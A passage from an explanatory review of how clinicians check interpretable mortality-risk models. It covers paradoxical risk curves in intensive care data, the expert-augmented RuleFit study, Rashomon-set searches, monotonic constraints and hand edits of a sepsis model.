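Suppose 40 of 200 patients just below a threshold die, and 20 of 200 just above it. A jump fits these death rates exactly, at 20% and 10%, while a line gives about 17.5% and 12.5%. T is then about 1.0, so the outcomes are only 2.8 times as probable with the jump as with the line. 400 patients are therefore too few to show whether the death rate halves suddenly or gradually. With 4,000 patients and the same death rates, T would be about 10, and the outcomes would be nearly 30,000 times as probable with the jump.

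Risk is paradoxical when sicker patients appear safer than healthier ones. To find these cases, Lengerich and colleagues record whether each step of the curve goes up or down, and look for the point where the direction changes. They keep only the peaks, since a valley usually marks a healthy range, as with sodium. For both tests they retrain the model on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how certain the result is.

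Creatinine was one of the clearest cases. APACHE II, a widely used intensive care score, assigns more risk as creatinine increases, but in MIMIC-IV risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls sharply at higher values. In the same records, the use of continuous dialysis, which filters the blood around the clock, rises steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis protects the patients with the highest creatinine and that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from it.

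This explanation fits the step at 6 better than the step at 3, because risk is highest between 3 and 5, where dialysis has already become more common. People with long-standing kidney failure could also contribute to the fall. Their creatinine may be high all the time, so a high value does not necessarily signal a new crisis. If the model can't separate them from patients whose kidneys have just failed, risk could fall at high creatinine even if dialysis in intensive care made no difference. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

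Sodium shows a similar pattern in all three versions of the database. Risk is low in the healthy range of 135 to 145 and rises on either side, but falls again from 150 up. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment with water and electrolytes becomes more common as sodium rises, which fits the explanation that clinicians treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

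Other patterns faded over the decades. In the oldest data, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60, while in newer data only the jump at 80 remains. A steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen also flattened. These changes support the treatment explanation, since medical practice changed over that time while human biology did not. They don't prove it, because the hospital's patients and record-keeping may also have changed.

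Without treatment records, researchers can easily credit treatment for any fall in a risk curve. Agarwal and colleagues attributed a drop in risk at very high bilirubin, a waste product of old red blood cells, to dialysis and other critical care. They had no explanation for another drop, near a bilirubin of 35. Lengerich and colleagues' approach is stronger because they checked whether treatment increased where risk fell, and the check could have shown that it did not.

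### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A team can check the possible causes in order, starting with those that need only the training data. Sparse data and coding errors are quick to find, and checking for them first keeps the team from investigating whether treatment explains a dip that came from replacing missing values with averages.

1. Count the patients and deaths in the part of the curve that looks wrong. With 40 patients and a risk of 10%, the standard error is about 0.5 log-odds, so a departure of less than 1 could easily be chance. In their readmission study, Hegselmann and colleagues used histograms in this way to ignore fluctuations where there were few patients.

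2. Retrain the model on resampled data and see whether the departure returns. Add up the curves of closely related inputs and check whether the sum is steadier than its parts. Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, also retrained on increasingly large portions of their data on 158,629 births. They measured how far each curve was from the one learned from all the data. If a departure is still shrinking as patients are added, it is too early to explain it.

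3. Find out how the hospital recorded the measurement. The team should know how many patients had no value, what number stands in for it, and whether the odd part of the curve lies at that number. It should also ask whether the units, equipment or procedure changed, as with the clotting test in Münster. Chen and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict which patients lack a value. In the intensive care data, urea was more often missing when body temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors ordered fewer blood tests for patients who seemed well. Clinicians' disagreements with mortality data have also exposed errors concerning intubation and the oxygen ratio in the MIMIC data.

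4. Plot how often patients received each relevant treatment along the same axis as the risk curve. Before looking, the team should write down where treatment ought to increase if it explains the departure. Otherwise some treatment will probably seem to fit. For a yes-or-no input like asthma, the team can compare how often patients with and without the condition went to intensive care, and how ill they were on arrival.

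5. List what else might differ between these patients and the others, add it to the model and retrain. If the departure shrinks, the curve was probably absorbing the effect of something the model lacked. Developers should include inputs that an automatic selection step discarded. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that their own selection may have removed important ones, which nobody inspecting the finished curves could have noticed.

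6. Train the model separately on data from another hospital or period and compare the curves. Testing the original model's accuracy elsewhere is not enough. Bosschieter and colleagues tested their models on hospitals whose patients had played no part in training, which shows that the predictions carry over. It doesn't show that a particular jump does. Their curve for body mass index has jumps that they presume come from clinical interventions, and if so, hospitals with other practices should have jumps in other places. They also filled in missing measurements with the average, so a jump at the average would need the check in step 3 first.

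The fall in risk at high creatinine passes most of these checks. It appears in tens of thousands of intensive care stays, and dialysis becomes more common within the range where risk falls. It also appears above 5 mg/dL in the pneumonia data, which come from 78 other hospitals, mostly decades earlier. The fall is therefore probably real in treated patients, and a physician is also right to expect untreated kidney failure to become steadily more dangerous. Omitted variables are the weakest point, which a team could address by adding an input for long-term dialysis.

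Some departures will remain unexplained, like the peak at age 60 in the Münster model. The team should then record that it doesn't know the cause. Whether to use the curve anyway depends on what the hospital will do with the prediction. An unexplained peak matters less in a forecast of how many beds will be needed than in a decision about who can leave intensive care.

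## Clinicians' estimates against mortality data: an experiment with 126 rules

When physicians disagree with hospital records, either may be wrong. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Efstathios Gennatas and colleagues asked fifteen clinicians to estimate the risk of death in 126 groups of intensive care patients and compared the answers with the recorded deaths. They investigated the largest disagreements, then tested whether a model does better on changed data when it stops relying on the disputed groups.

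### Rating the groups

The data were 24,508 cases from MIMIC-II, collected between 2001 and 2008, each with 17 inputs such as age, heart rate and coma score. Gennatas and colleagues used RuleFit, which grows many small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule, for example "older than 75, systolic pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". RuleFit then fits a logistic regression with every rule as a yes-or-no input, using a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Of about 2,000 rules, 126 had nonzero coefficients.

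The clinicians worked in hospital wards and intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco. A web page showed them one rule at a time, in random order, with the median and range of each measurement for the patients who fit the rule and for all patients. They rated the group's risk on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase" without seeing any death rates. The task took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. The patient records came from a different hospital, so the clinicians' estimates were unlikely to share the quirks of those records.

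The researchers ranked the rules by their average rating, from lowest to highest perceived risk. The actual death rate rose from each fifth of this ranking to the next, which shows that the clinicians knew something about which patients would die.

### The rank difference

To find the exceptions, Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules a second time, by recorded death rate, and subtracted:

rank difference = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians' average rating

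The paper defines the subtraction in both directions, but its table of results subtracts the clinicians' rank from the death-rate rank. A negative value means that clinicians considered the group riskier than its death rate indicates. One rule selects patients with a heart rate of at least 93, a coma score of 8 or less and fairly normal urea. Its rank difference is −43, which would result, for instance, if the group ranked 67th of 126 by death rate and 110th by clinicians' estimates, with higher ranks meaning greater risk.

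Ranks make it possible to compare ratings on a five-point scale with death rates, so clinicians don't have to estimate probabilities. But they don't show how large a disagreement is. If many groups have similar death rates, a small change in one group's rate can move it dozens of places. Some of the 126 rules must also tie in the clinicians' ranking, because fifteen answers on a five-point scale can produce only 61 different averages. The differences between the two rankings must add up to zero, so if a data fault moves some groups down the ranking by death rate, others move up, and clinicians may seem to have underrated them.

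The researchers examined the most extreme 5% of rules in each direction, six on each side. This procedure selects twelve rules however well the clinicians do, so the number selected doesn't measure disagreement. The size of the differences is more informative. The smallest difference among the twelve was around 40 places. If the clinicians had ranked the rules at random, about a tenth of the rules would have differed by more than 86 places.

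### What ratings of groups leave untested

Asking about whole groups is easier for clinicians because they don't have to imagine two patients who match on every other input. It also lets anyone check their answers by counting deaths. But each rule combines several measurements, so a disagreement doesn't show which one caused it. Gennatas and colleagues had to judge which measurements had probably driven the clinicians' answers.

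The ratings also don't test the model's individual terms. A rule's coefficient, like a risk curve, describes what the rule adds when the other terms are held fixed. Suppose old age and low blood pressure each add 1.0 to the log-odds of dying, but patients with both are only 1.5 above the baseline. A third rule that selects patients with both will then get a coefficient of −0.5. Clinicians would correctly rate this group as the riskiest, so the rank difference would be small. But many would object if they saw the negative coefficient, or the same pattern on a plot.

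### Who was wrong in the largest disagreements

| Groups | Who saw more risk | Explanation in the paper | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coma score, fast heart rate (1 rule) | Clinicians | Data fault: coma scores of intubated patients | Strong |
| High oxygen ratio (2 rules) | Data | Data fault: filled-in averages, and no input for intubation | Strong |
| Low coma score, slower heart rate (3 rules) | Clinicians | Clinicians rated the risk higher than the data support | Unclear |
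| Older than about 74 but alert (2 rules) | Clinicians | Clinicians overrate age | Weak |
| High urea or bilirubin (4 rules) | Data | Clinicians underrate both | Moderate |

The evidence is strongest for the coma scores. Intubated patients have a breathing tube in the windpipe, so staff could not assess their responsiveness. MIMIC-II lists them with the lowest possible score, which normally means that a patient is deeply unconscious and gravely ill. The team that maintains the database confirmed this coding. MIMIC-II had no record of who was intubated, so Gennatas and colleagues reconstructed the group from the later MIMIC-III. Of the 1,236 patients with a coma score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 6 to 12 percentage points, so chance can't explain it.

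The intubated patients outnumber the others by more than five to one. The two groups' combined death rate is about 20%, so a model that can't tell them apart will greatly underestimate the danger of true unconsciousness. The clinicians rated the risk as if the scores reflected true unconsciousness.

Dong and Cremer (2011) noted in *Limitations of the use of the Glasgow Coma Scale* that the score requires an assessment of speech, which is often unavailable in intensive care, and that sedation makes it harder to interpret. Yet according to Gennatas and colleagues, papers using MIMIC-II had largely ignored the coding. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission*, a more recent study that uses MIMIC-IV, still lists the scores of sedated or ventilated patients as a key consideration.

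The finding about old age is much less secure. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 doesn't automatically raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's physiology is otherwise sound. But the patients covered by each of the two rules behind this conclusion have a median oxygen ratio of 332.6, exactly the average used to fill in missing values. Many of these patients had probably never had the test, and 94% of untested patients were not intubated. The groups may therefore have had few deaths because they contained many old people who were breathing well.

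The clinicians could not have seen this, because the web page would have shown the same median in both rows. More than half of all patients had the filled-in value, so it was also the median for the whole population. A fairer test of the clinicians' views on age would use only patients with a measured ratio.

The three rules with low coma scores and slower heart rates have the same median oxygen ratio, and they include the low scores that intubated patients received. One or both of these data faults could have lowered the rules' death rates.

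Earlier studies had linked both urea and bilirubin to mortality, which gives some support to the view that the clinicians underestimated the risk in these groups. But those studies don't show how the groups should rank against the other rules. Two of the four rules select mostly alert patients, and a good coma score may have reassured the clinicians even if they knew that high urea is dangerous. The coma-score fault could also explain some of the difference, because it moved other groups down the death-rate ranking.

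Of the twelve largest disagreements, three clearly came from data faults, and up to five more may have. That is a useful result for fifteen clinicians working for less than an hour each. But the researchers decided whether the clinicians or the data were wrong after seeing the disagreements, and they investigated only these twelve. A fault that affected the clinicians' ranking and the death rates in the same direction would not have appeared among them.

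### One important input, two reasons

Two of the disputed rules select patients with a high oxygen ratio (the P/F ratio). The clinicians rated these patients' risk lower than the data indicated. In this version of MIMIC-II, 54% of patients had no measured ratio and were assigned the average of the measured values, 332.6.

The thresholds in the two rules, 336.67 and 342.31, are just above the filled-in value, so they exclude every patient without a measurement. About 60% of the patients with a measured ratio were intubated, compared with 6% of the rest. A ratio above 336.67 indicates good lungs, but it also means the ratio was measured, so the patient is likely to be on a ventilator.

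Among patients above that threshold, 4.6% of those without a tube died, compared with 13% of those with one. If 60% were intubated, the overall rate would be

0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% = 9.6%

This is close to the 10% recorded for one of the two rules. The clinicians were right about what a high ratio means for the lungs, but most patients in the group were at risk for another reason, which the clinicians could not see.

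Gennatas and colleagues also trained one random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict deaths and another to predict the clinicians' ratings. The oxygen ratio was the most important input in both, but the first model used it largely as a sign of intubation, while the clinicians were thinking about lung function. Comparing only the two lists of important inputs would not have shown this difference.

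To support this explanation, the researchers predicted intubation from the other inputs and were right 97% of the time. This shows that the inputs contain information about whether a patient was intubated, but not how much the mortality model relies on it. A more direct test would be to add intubation as an input and check whether the oxygen ratio becomes less important.

Chen and colleagues also found the problem with filled-in oxygen ratios by noticing a dip in a risk curve, without asking any clinicians for ratings. Gennatas and colleagues credit two of them, Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, with pointing out the problem. The dip was easier to spot than two odd thresholds just above the average.

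### Dropping the disputed rules

If disagreement often signals a fault in the records, a model that relies less on disputed rules should hold up better when the records change. Gennatas and colleagues trained models on 70% of the MIMIC-II cases and tested them on three sets of patients:

- the remaining 30% of MIMIC-II;
- the same patients as in MIMIC-II, but with the values that MIMIC-III gives them after its maintainers rebuilt many variables from the raw data;
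- new patients from 2008 to 2012.

The researchers removed rules in stages, starting with the most disputed, which were those with the largest rank differences. ROC-AUC fell on the remaining MIMIC-II patients, as expected, because RuleFit had chosen all the rules for their ability to predict in that database. On the recoded and later data, ROC-AUC rose when the most disputed rules were removed. It fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules were left, probably because the model had become too simple.

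Models restricted to the less disputed rules also needed less training data. On the recoded patients, they stopped improving at about 400 training patients, while models with all 126 rules kept improving until about 800. The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on MIMIC-III, so the clinicians' input seems to have helped with the change in the records and not with prediction in general.

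This is the best evidence in the study that disagreement can predict failure on changed data, although it has several weaknesses. Gennatas and colleagues report that the reduced models were significantly better, with a p-value of about 0.001 for ROC-AUC. The test compares ten training samples of 6,400 cases with ten others, and the samples overlap heavily because all were drawn from the same set of about 17,000. The result is unlikely to depend on which patients went into training, but the p-value doesn't measure how well the method would work at another hospital.

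The reduced models also had fewer rules, and a simpler model may perform better when conditions change, regardless of which rules were removed. Removing the same number of rules at random would show how much of the gain came from the clinicians' estimates.

All the patients came from one hospital, which changed its record-keeping software in 2008, the same year used to separate the old patients from the new ones. The test on later patients therefore reflects changes in both medicine and record-keeping. Success on the recoded data might come mostly from avoiding errors that the new coding corrected, which would be useful but more limited than learning how disease works.

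Gennatas and colleagues favour the broader interpretation. They argue that true causal knowledge does not change with the dataset, and that the results suggest the clinicians supplied some of this knowledge. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a related approach, in which developers use causal knowledge to choose a model's inputs, partly to avoid inputs that vary between settings.

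Other evidence is less favourable to causal selection. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks, including some in health. Models with all the available inputs were always more accurate than models with only causal ones, in the setting where they were trained and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in new settings. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) tested its models on patients older than those in the training data. Its causal-only model was designed for such changes, but a version that added the non-causal inputs did even better.

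These studies selected whole inputs because they were causal, while Gennatas and colleagues removed individual rules that clinicians disputed, so both results could be right. The clinicians may have helped simply because their estimates didn't depend on how one database coded coma scores.

### Disagreement as a penalty

Instead of deleting rules, a developer can reduce their influence. Gennatas and colleagues propose choosing the coefficients that minimise

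Σᵢ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σₖ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σₖ (|Dₖ|/Sₖ)|cₖ|

The first part adds up the prediction error over patients. For patient i, yᵢ is the outcome, and rᵢₖ is 1 if the patient fits rule k and 0 otherwise. Each cₖ is a rule's coefficient, and L measures how far the prediction is from the outcome. The second part penalizes large coefficients on disputed rules. Dₖ is the rank difference and Sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so for the same rank difference, the penalty is larger when the clinicians agreed more closely with one another. With a rank difference of 40, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a weight of 80, and a standard deviation of 1 gives a weight of 40.

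λ controls how much the model relies on the clinicians' ratings. The ratings have no effect when λ is zero, and the model keeps only rules with no rank difference when λ is very high.

The paper's "soft" version replaces the weight with 1 + γ|Dₖ|/(Sₖ + 4M), where M is the largest standard deviation for any rule and γ sets the strength of the extra penalty. It also uses a penalty that shrinks the coefficients without setting them to zero. The results were similar to those from deleting rules. However, the clinicians' agreement with one another has little effect, because the term 4M keeps the denominator between 4M and 5M. For the same |Dₖ|, a unanimous verdict adds at most 25% more to the penalty than the most divided one.

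Neither formula accounts for whether the clinicians or the data were wrong. Gennatas and colleagues believe that the clinicians underestimated the risk of high urea, yet the penalty would weaken the urea rules just as it weakens rules based on miscoded coma scores. A team that has investigated a disagreement could set the penalty to zero where the data turned out to be right.

Choosing λ is also difficult. If the validation patients resemble the training patients and there are enough of them, the best value will be zero, because the clinicians' input helps only when conditions differ from those in the training data. A developer therefore needs data from a different hospital or period to tune the method, and more data to test it. Gennatas and colleagues recommend using separate institutions for training, validation and testing.

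### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication. Its model predicts whether a child in intensive care will come off a ventilator successfully. The team trained the model on children from one unit, then tested it on later patients from that unit and on children from another. Twenty-five clinicians, including nurses and respiratory therapists, rated 46 rules, and their average ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in actual success rates.

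| Model | ROC-AUC, same unit | ROC-AUC, other unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Three most disputed rules removed | 0.814 | 0.799 |

As in the original experiment, performance fell slightly on familiar data and improved elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.002 to 0.013, but Digitale and colleagues consider the gain too small to matter clinically. They had no separate data for deciding how many rules to remove, so they reported six versions, and the table shows the one that scored best. Removing one or five rules also produced gains whose confidence intervals excluded zero, but removing seven or more, or using the soft penalty, did not. Both units belong to the same academic medical centre.

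The clinicians' ratings didn't reveal any major data faults this time. The most disputed rule selected children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. It had the lowest success rate of all 46 rules, so it ranked 1st, but the clinicians ranked it 43rd. Dividing the difference of −42 by the standard deviation of 0.65 gives about −65, by far the most extreme value in the study.

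Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misunderstood this rule. They may have assumed that the children were ready to come off the ventilator, when most had simply not been on it for long. The outcome made this mistake more likely because it counted a child as a failure if nobody tried to remove the tube, so it partly measured when staff chose to try. But the pattern also failed to hold in new patients. The success rate in this group was 0% in the training data, 20% among later patients in the same unit and 40% in the other unit. The rule was therefore unstable, as the disagreement had suggested, even though the clinicians may have rated it for the wrong reason.

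Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, tested a similar method across two countries. They trained a model in Guangzhou to warn of dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen, and tested it on Boston patients from MIMIC-III. They measured F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events caught. On the Guangzhou test patients, an automatic penalty cut the model from 3,198 rules to 389 and raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.52. Clinicians' review and retraining then cut it to 180 rules and raised F1 to 0.56. The automatic penalty raised F1 as much as the clinicians' review and retraining did, which is one more reason to want a control with randomly removed rules.

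On the Boston patients, the final system scored 0.53, while the original random forest scored 0.46 at its default setting and 0.48 after tuning. These differences include the effect of the automatic pruning, so they don't isolate the clinicians' contribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system misses many events. It caught 1,045 of 2,529, typically 20 minutes ahead, while the tuned forest caught 1,109, typically 40 minutes ahead.

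Other researchers use clinical opinion to score a method instead of to find faults. In *CRTRE* (2024), nine doctors rated how strongly they agreed that each extracted rule was causal, and the method scored higher when its ranking matched theirs. Under this approach, a disagreement like the one over coma scores would only have lowered the method's score.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model instead of clinicians to judge whether each proposed rule is plausible, and instructs it to act as a clinical expert. The method also calls for round, clinically meaningful thresholds. These make rules easier to use at the bedside, but rounding would have removed a clue in the MIMIC-II data, where an oxygen threshold of 336.67 lay just above the average used to fill in missing values.

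## Making the model agree: constraints, edits and choice among equally accurate models

When physicians reject a curve, a hospital can drop it, as the Münster team did, but the model then loses whatever that measurement contributed. Developers can often keep the measurement and change its curve instead, by picking another model that predicts equally well, retraining with a rule about the curve's shape, or redrawing the curve by hand. These changes often reduce accuracy only slightly because many different models usually fit the same patient records about equally well, which researchers call underspecification.

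### Equally accurate models with different curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues trained additive models on ten datasets, six of them medical. They compared EBMs with another kind of boosted trees, splines, and FLAM, which penalises jumps between neighbouring values. The four methods' average ROC-AUCs were between 0.864 and 0.866, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer any of them.

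Their curves sometimes differed completely. On data about whether criminal defendants reoffend, FLAM's curve for length of stay was flat while the spline curve rose steeply, although the two models scored 0.742 and 0.743. On the MIMIC-II intensive care data, the EBM and FLAM both showed the dip at the filled-in oxygen ratio of 332. Splines bend too gradually to follow such a dip, so the spline curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. A physician who saw only the spline curve would not have seen the sharp dip, and so could not have questioned it.

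An algorithm can also add a jump or drop that isn't in the data. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes for the MIMIC-II patients from a model with a smooth blood pressure curve, then trained each method on them. The EBM and the other boosted trees still learned a drop near 175 and a jump near 225. The curve learned from the real outcomes looks odd at both values, among other places, which they attribute to treatment. That explanation may still be right, but a jump in an EBM's curve isn't enough to support it.

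A contradiction between a learned curve and physicians' knowledge may therefore come from the particular model that was fitted rather than from the data. Before looking for a cause in the hospital's treatment or record-keeping, a team can check whether an equally accurate model avoids the contradiction.

### Searching the good models for an acceptable curve

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, turned this check into a calculation. They count a model as good if its loss is within a set margin, usually 1%, of the lowest possible. The loss is the average prediction error plus small penalties for large or jagged curves. Researchers call all the good models together the Rashomon set.

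Once the bins are fixed, an additive model is just a list of heights, one for each bin of each curve. Call this list ω, and call the list at the centre of the set ω₀. Near its minimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the good models fill a region shaped like a stretched sphere:

(ω − ω₀)ᵀ Q (ω − ω₀) ≤ 1

The matrix Q describes how quickly the loss grows in each direction. To look for a rising curve, a developer minimises the left-hand side while requiring each bin to be at least as high as the one before. If the minimum is 1 or less, a good model with a rising curve exists, and the calculation returns it. Otherwise, the set contains no such model, apart from any that lie outside the stretched sphere.

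A curve has more room to move where there are few patients. If one bin moves by δ log-odds and everything else stays the same, the loss rises by about

½ w p(1 − p) δ²

where w is the share of patients in the bin and p is their risk. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.30, which makes the margin 0.003, and the risk is 10%. A bin with 30% of the patients can then move by about 0.5, and a bin with 5% by about 1.2. Both can move further if other curves compensate.

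Zhong and colleagues found an extreme case in MIMIC-II. They sampled 10,000 good models, and the curve for the oxygen ratio jumped downwards near 330 in 7,012 of them and upwards in some of the others. The bin at the jump holds only about three of the 24,508 patients, so its height hardly affects the loss. The paper links the jump to averages filled in for missing values, but more than half of the patients have the filled-in value, so they can't be in a bin this small.

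Other curves can vary much less. In a dataset on diabetes in 768 women, glucose was the most important input in every good model, and its curve kept the same almost steadily rising shape even in the models that relied on it most and least. The blood pressure curve could vary more than the glucose curve, but less than the freer curves described above. The search took 0.04 seconds to find a good model whose blood pressure curve only falls. Two more specific requests, each to remove a jump near 60 in a particular way, fell outside the set of good models, and the closest good curves still had a small step there. These requests were illustrations, and the search works the same way whether or not a request makes medical sense.

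On new patients, MIMIC-II models sampled with a 1% margin had an average ROC-AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.803 for the best-fitting model. With a 10% margin, the average fell to 0.784.

Even with a 1% margin, two models can count as equally accurate when the data clearly favour one of them. The invented creatinine curve used earlier to illustrate the violation score fell by 0.90 above 5 mg/dL, and with 2,000 patients chance was an unlikely explanation. Raising the top interval by 0.90 would remove the fall and add only about 0.002 to the average loss per patient, which is within the margin of 0.003. Over 2,000 patients, that adds up to about 4, which makes the recorded outcomes about 50 times less probable.

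### Constraining the shape during training

Developers can also impose the shape from the start with a monotonic constraint, a rule that a curve may only rise or only fall. With boosted trees, the software rejects any cut that would put the predictions on its two sides in the wrong order, and it limits later cuts so that they can't reverse that order. If no tree's output falls as the input rises, the sum of their outputs can't fall either.

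Jacqueline Vallon and colleagues tested such constraints in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. Their data came from a US national database and covered 85,432 patients who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. The models used 23 inputs to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

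The researchers surveyed five clinicians on how an increase in each input would affect survival if the others stayed fixed. When a majority expected the same direction, the researchers discussed that input with their main clinical collaborator. They then required that predicted survival never rise as any of nine inputs increased: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the blood marker PSA, and two Gleason grades, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look.

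The models were boosted trees that combine several inputs, so they had no risk curves to inspect. Vallon and colleagues drew partial dependence plots instead. To find the height of the plot for a given stage, they assigned that stage to every test patient, left the patients' other values alone, and averaged the model's predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, zᵢ)

Here v is the assigned value, zᵢ stands for patient i's other measurements, f is the model's prediction and n is the number of patients.

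For an additive model without interaction surfaces, the same averaging on the log-odds scale gives back the risk curve, shifted up or down. For trees that combine inputs, the average can hide opposite effects. If a later stage lowers predicted survival by ten points for half the patients and raises it by ten points for the other half, the plot is flat. The average also includes some patients who could not exist, because one of the four stage measures is largely derived from the other three. The constraint is stricter than the plot because it applies to every patient's prediction.

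Even after training on 68,345 patients, the unconstrained model's curves for tumour stage, PSA and one of the Gleason grades rose in places where clinicians expected them only to fall, including ranges with plenty of patients. The constraints removed these reversals. ROC-AUC on the 17,087 held-out patients was 0.77 both with and without the constraints.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved the scores only with 100 or 200 training patients, when the data contained little information. With more patients, models with and without the constraints scored about the same. Their predictions for individual patients grew closer as the training sets grew, but then the gap levelled off. The constraints therefore still changed individual predictions even when they made no difference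 to the overall score.

When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or stage, the model did significantly worse at every training size. This shows that the data rule out some curve shapes. But because all nine directions were wrong, including the one for age, the experiment doesn't show that a single wrong constraint on a weak input would lower the score enough to notice.

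### Whether clinicians recognised the constrained model

Vallon and colleagues also asked six clinicians to compare the two kinds of model. Each clinician judged 36 patients, for a total of 216, without knowing how the models differed. For each patient, they saw a SHAP bar plot from each model, showing the five most influential inputs and how far each raised or lowered predicted survival. They chose the plot they thought showed the better prediction. The models had been trained on only 400 patients, and the researchers deliberately picked many cases in which the two models differed a lot.

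The clinicians chose the constrained model for 47.7% of the patients (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so as a group they showed no preference for it. The researchers report this figure in an appendix and emphasise a regression in the main text. For each patient, they measured how much the two explanations differed by summing the absolute differences between the models' SHAP values. With each additional unit of difference, the odds of choosing the constrained model rose by a factor of 1.34 (a log-odds increase of 0.2947, p = 0.031). The researchers take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the models differ enough.

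If clinicians had guessed when the plots were similar and recognised the constrained model when they were different, they would have chosen it more than half the time overall. Instead, they chose it less than half the time, though more often as the differences grew. This suggests either that they leaned towards the unconstrained model when the differences were small, or that chance produced part of the pattern. The regression also didn't adjust for which clinician answered, and only one clinician saw each patient, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have agreed with each other.

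The bar plots may be partly responsible. A curve breaks a monotonic constraint when it rises where it should fall, or falls where it should rise, but a bar plot for one patient shows the curve's height only at that patient's value. The clinicians therefore could not directly see the fault that the constraints had removed. Showing them the partial dependence plots would have been a fairer test.

### An earlier experiment with dementia rules

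Experts who saw whole models preferred the constrained ones. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained a program to write short lists of if-then rules for detecting early dementia. Without constraints, the average list had 4.65 conditions, and 2.13 of them pointed the wrong way. One list classified patients over 86 as normal if they needed more than two attempts to repeat an address. With constraints, the program could count mistakes only as signs of impairment. Its accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 90.6% without constraints and 88.1% with every constraint reversed.

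Two neurologists then rated 16 lists of each kind, from 0 to 10, for how willing they would be to follow them:

| | Unconstrained lists | Constrained lists |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist involved in the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Outside neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The outside neurologist didn't know the purpose of the study, so those ratings are better evidence. This neurologist clearly preferred the constrained lists but was reluctant to use either kind. For both neurologists, willingness to use a list was more closely related to its number of violations than to its length.

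A later paper on the same method, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why the program broke the constraints when they were not enforced. First, conditions near the end of a rule are based on few patients, so chance patterns can look informative. Second, several conditions are often equally informative, and the program has to pick one. They cite an earlier search that found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 training examples. *Falling Rule Lists* (2014) similarly concludes that the set of accurate models is often large enough to include some that people can interpret.

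### Editing a sepsis model by hand

A constraint applies along a whole curve, but physicians may object to only one dip in it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program that displays an additive model's curves and lets users drag, flatten or smooth any part of them.

One of its first uses was on a model that predicted whether a child would be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the research team had trained the model on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital. The same physician made the edits during a video call, after discussing them with three other researchers.

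| Measurement | Problem with the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Peak near 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | No physiological reason for a higher risk than at 95°F |
| Temperature | Dip from 103 to 104°F | Flattened | Doctors may delay treatment to see whether fever medicine works |
| Temperature | Small dips from 104 to 105.5°F | Allowed only to rise | A dip could cost a sick child necessary care |
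| Breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is more than 21 below normal | Flattened | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates from 7 to 40 above normal | Allowed only to rise | Risk should rise with an already high rate |
| Systolic pressure | Risk falls when pressure is more than 15 below normal | Raised to the level at 15 below | False alarms are safer than missed cases |
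| Systolic pressure | Risk fluctuates around 60 to 80 above normal | Smoothed | No physiological explanation |

The physician's general view was that "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." However, the physician did not remove a sudden rise in risk at extremely high blood pressure. Those readings were probably errors, but a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case.

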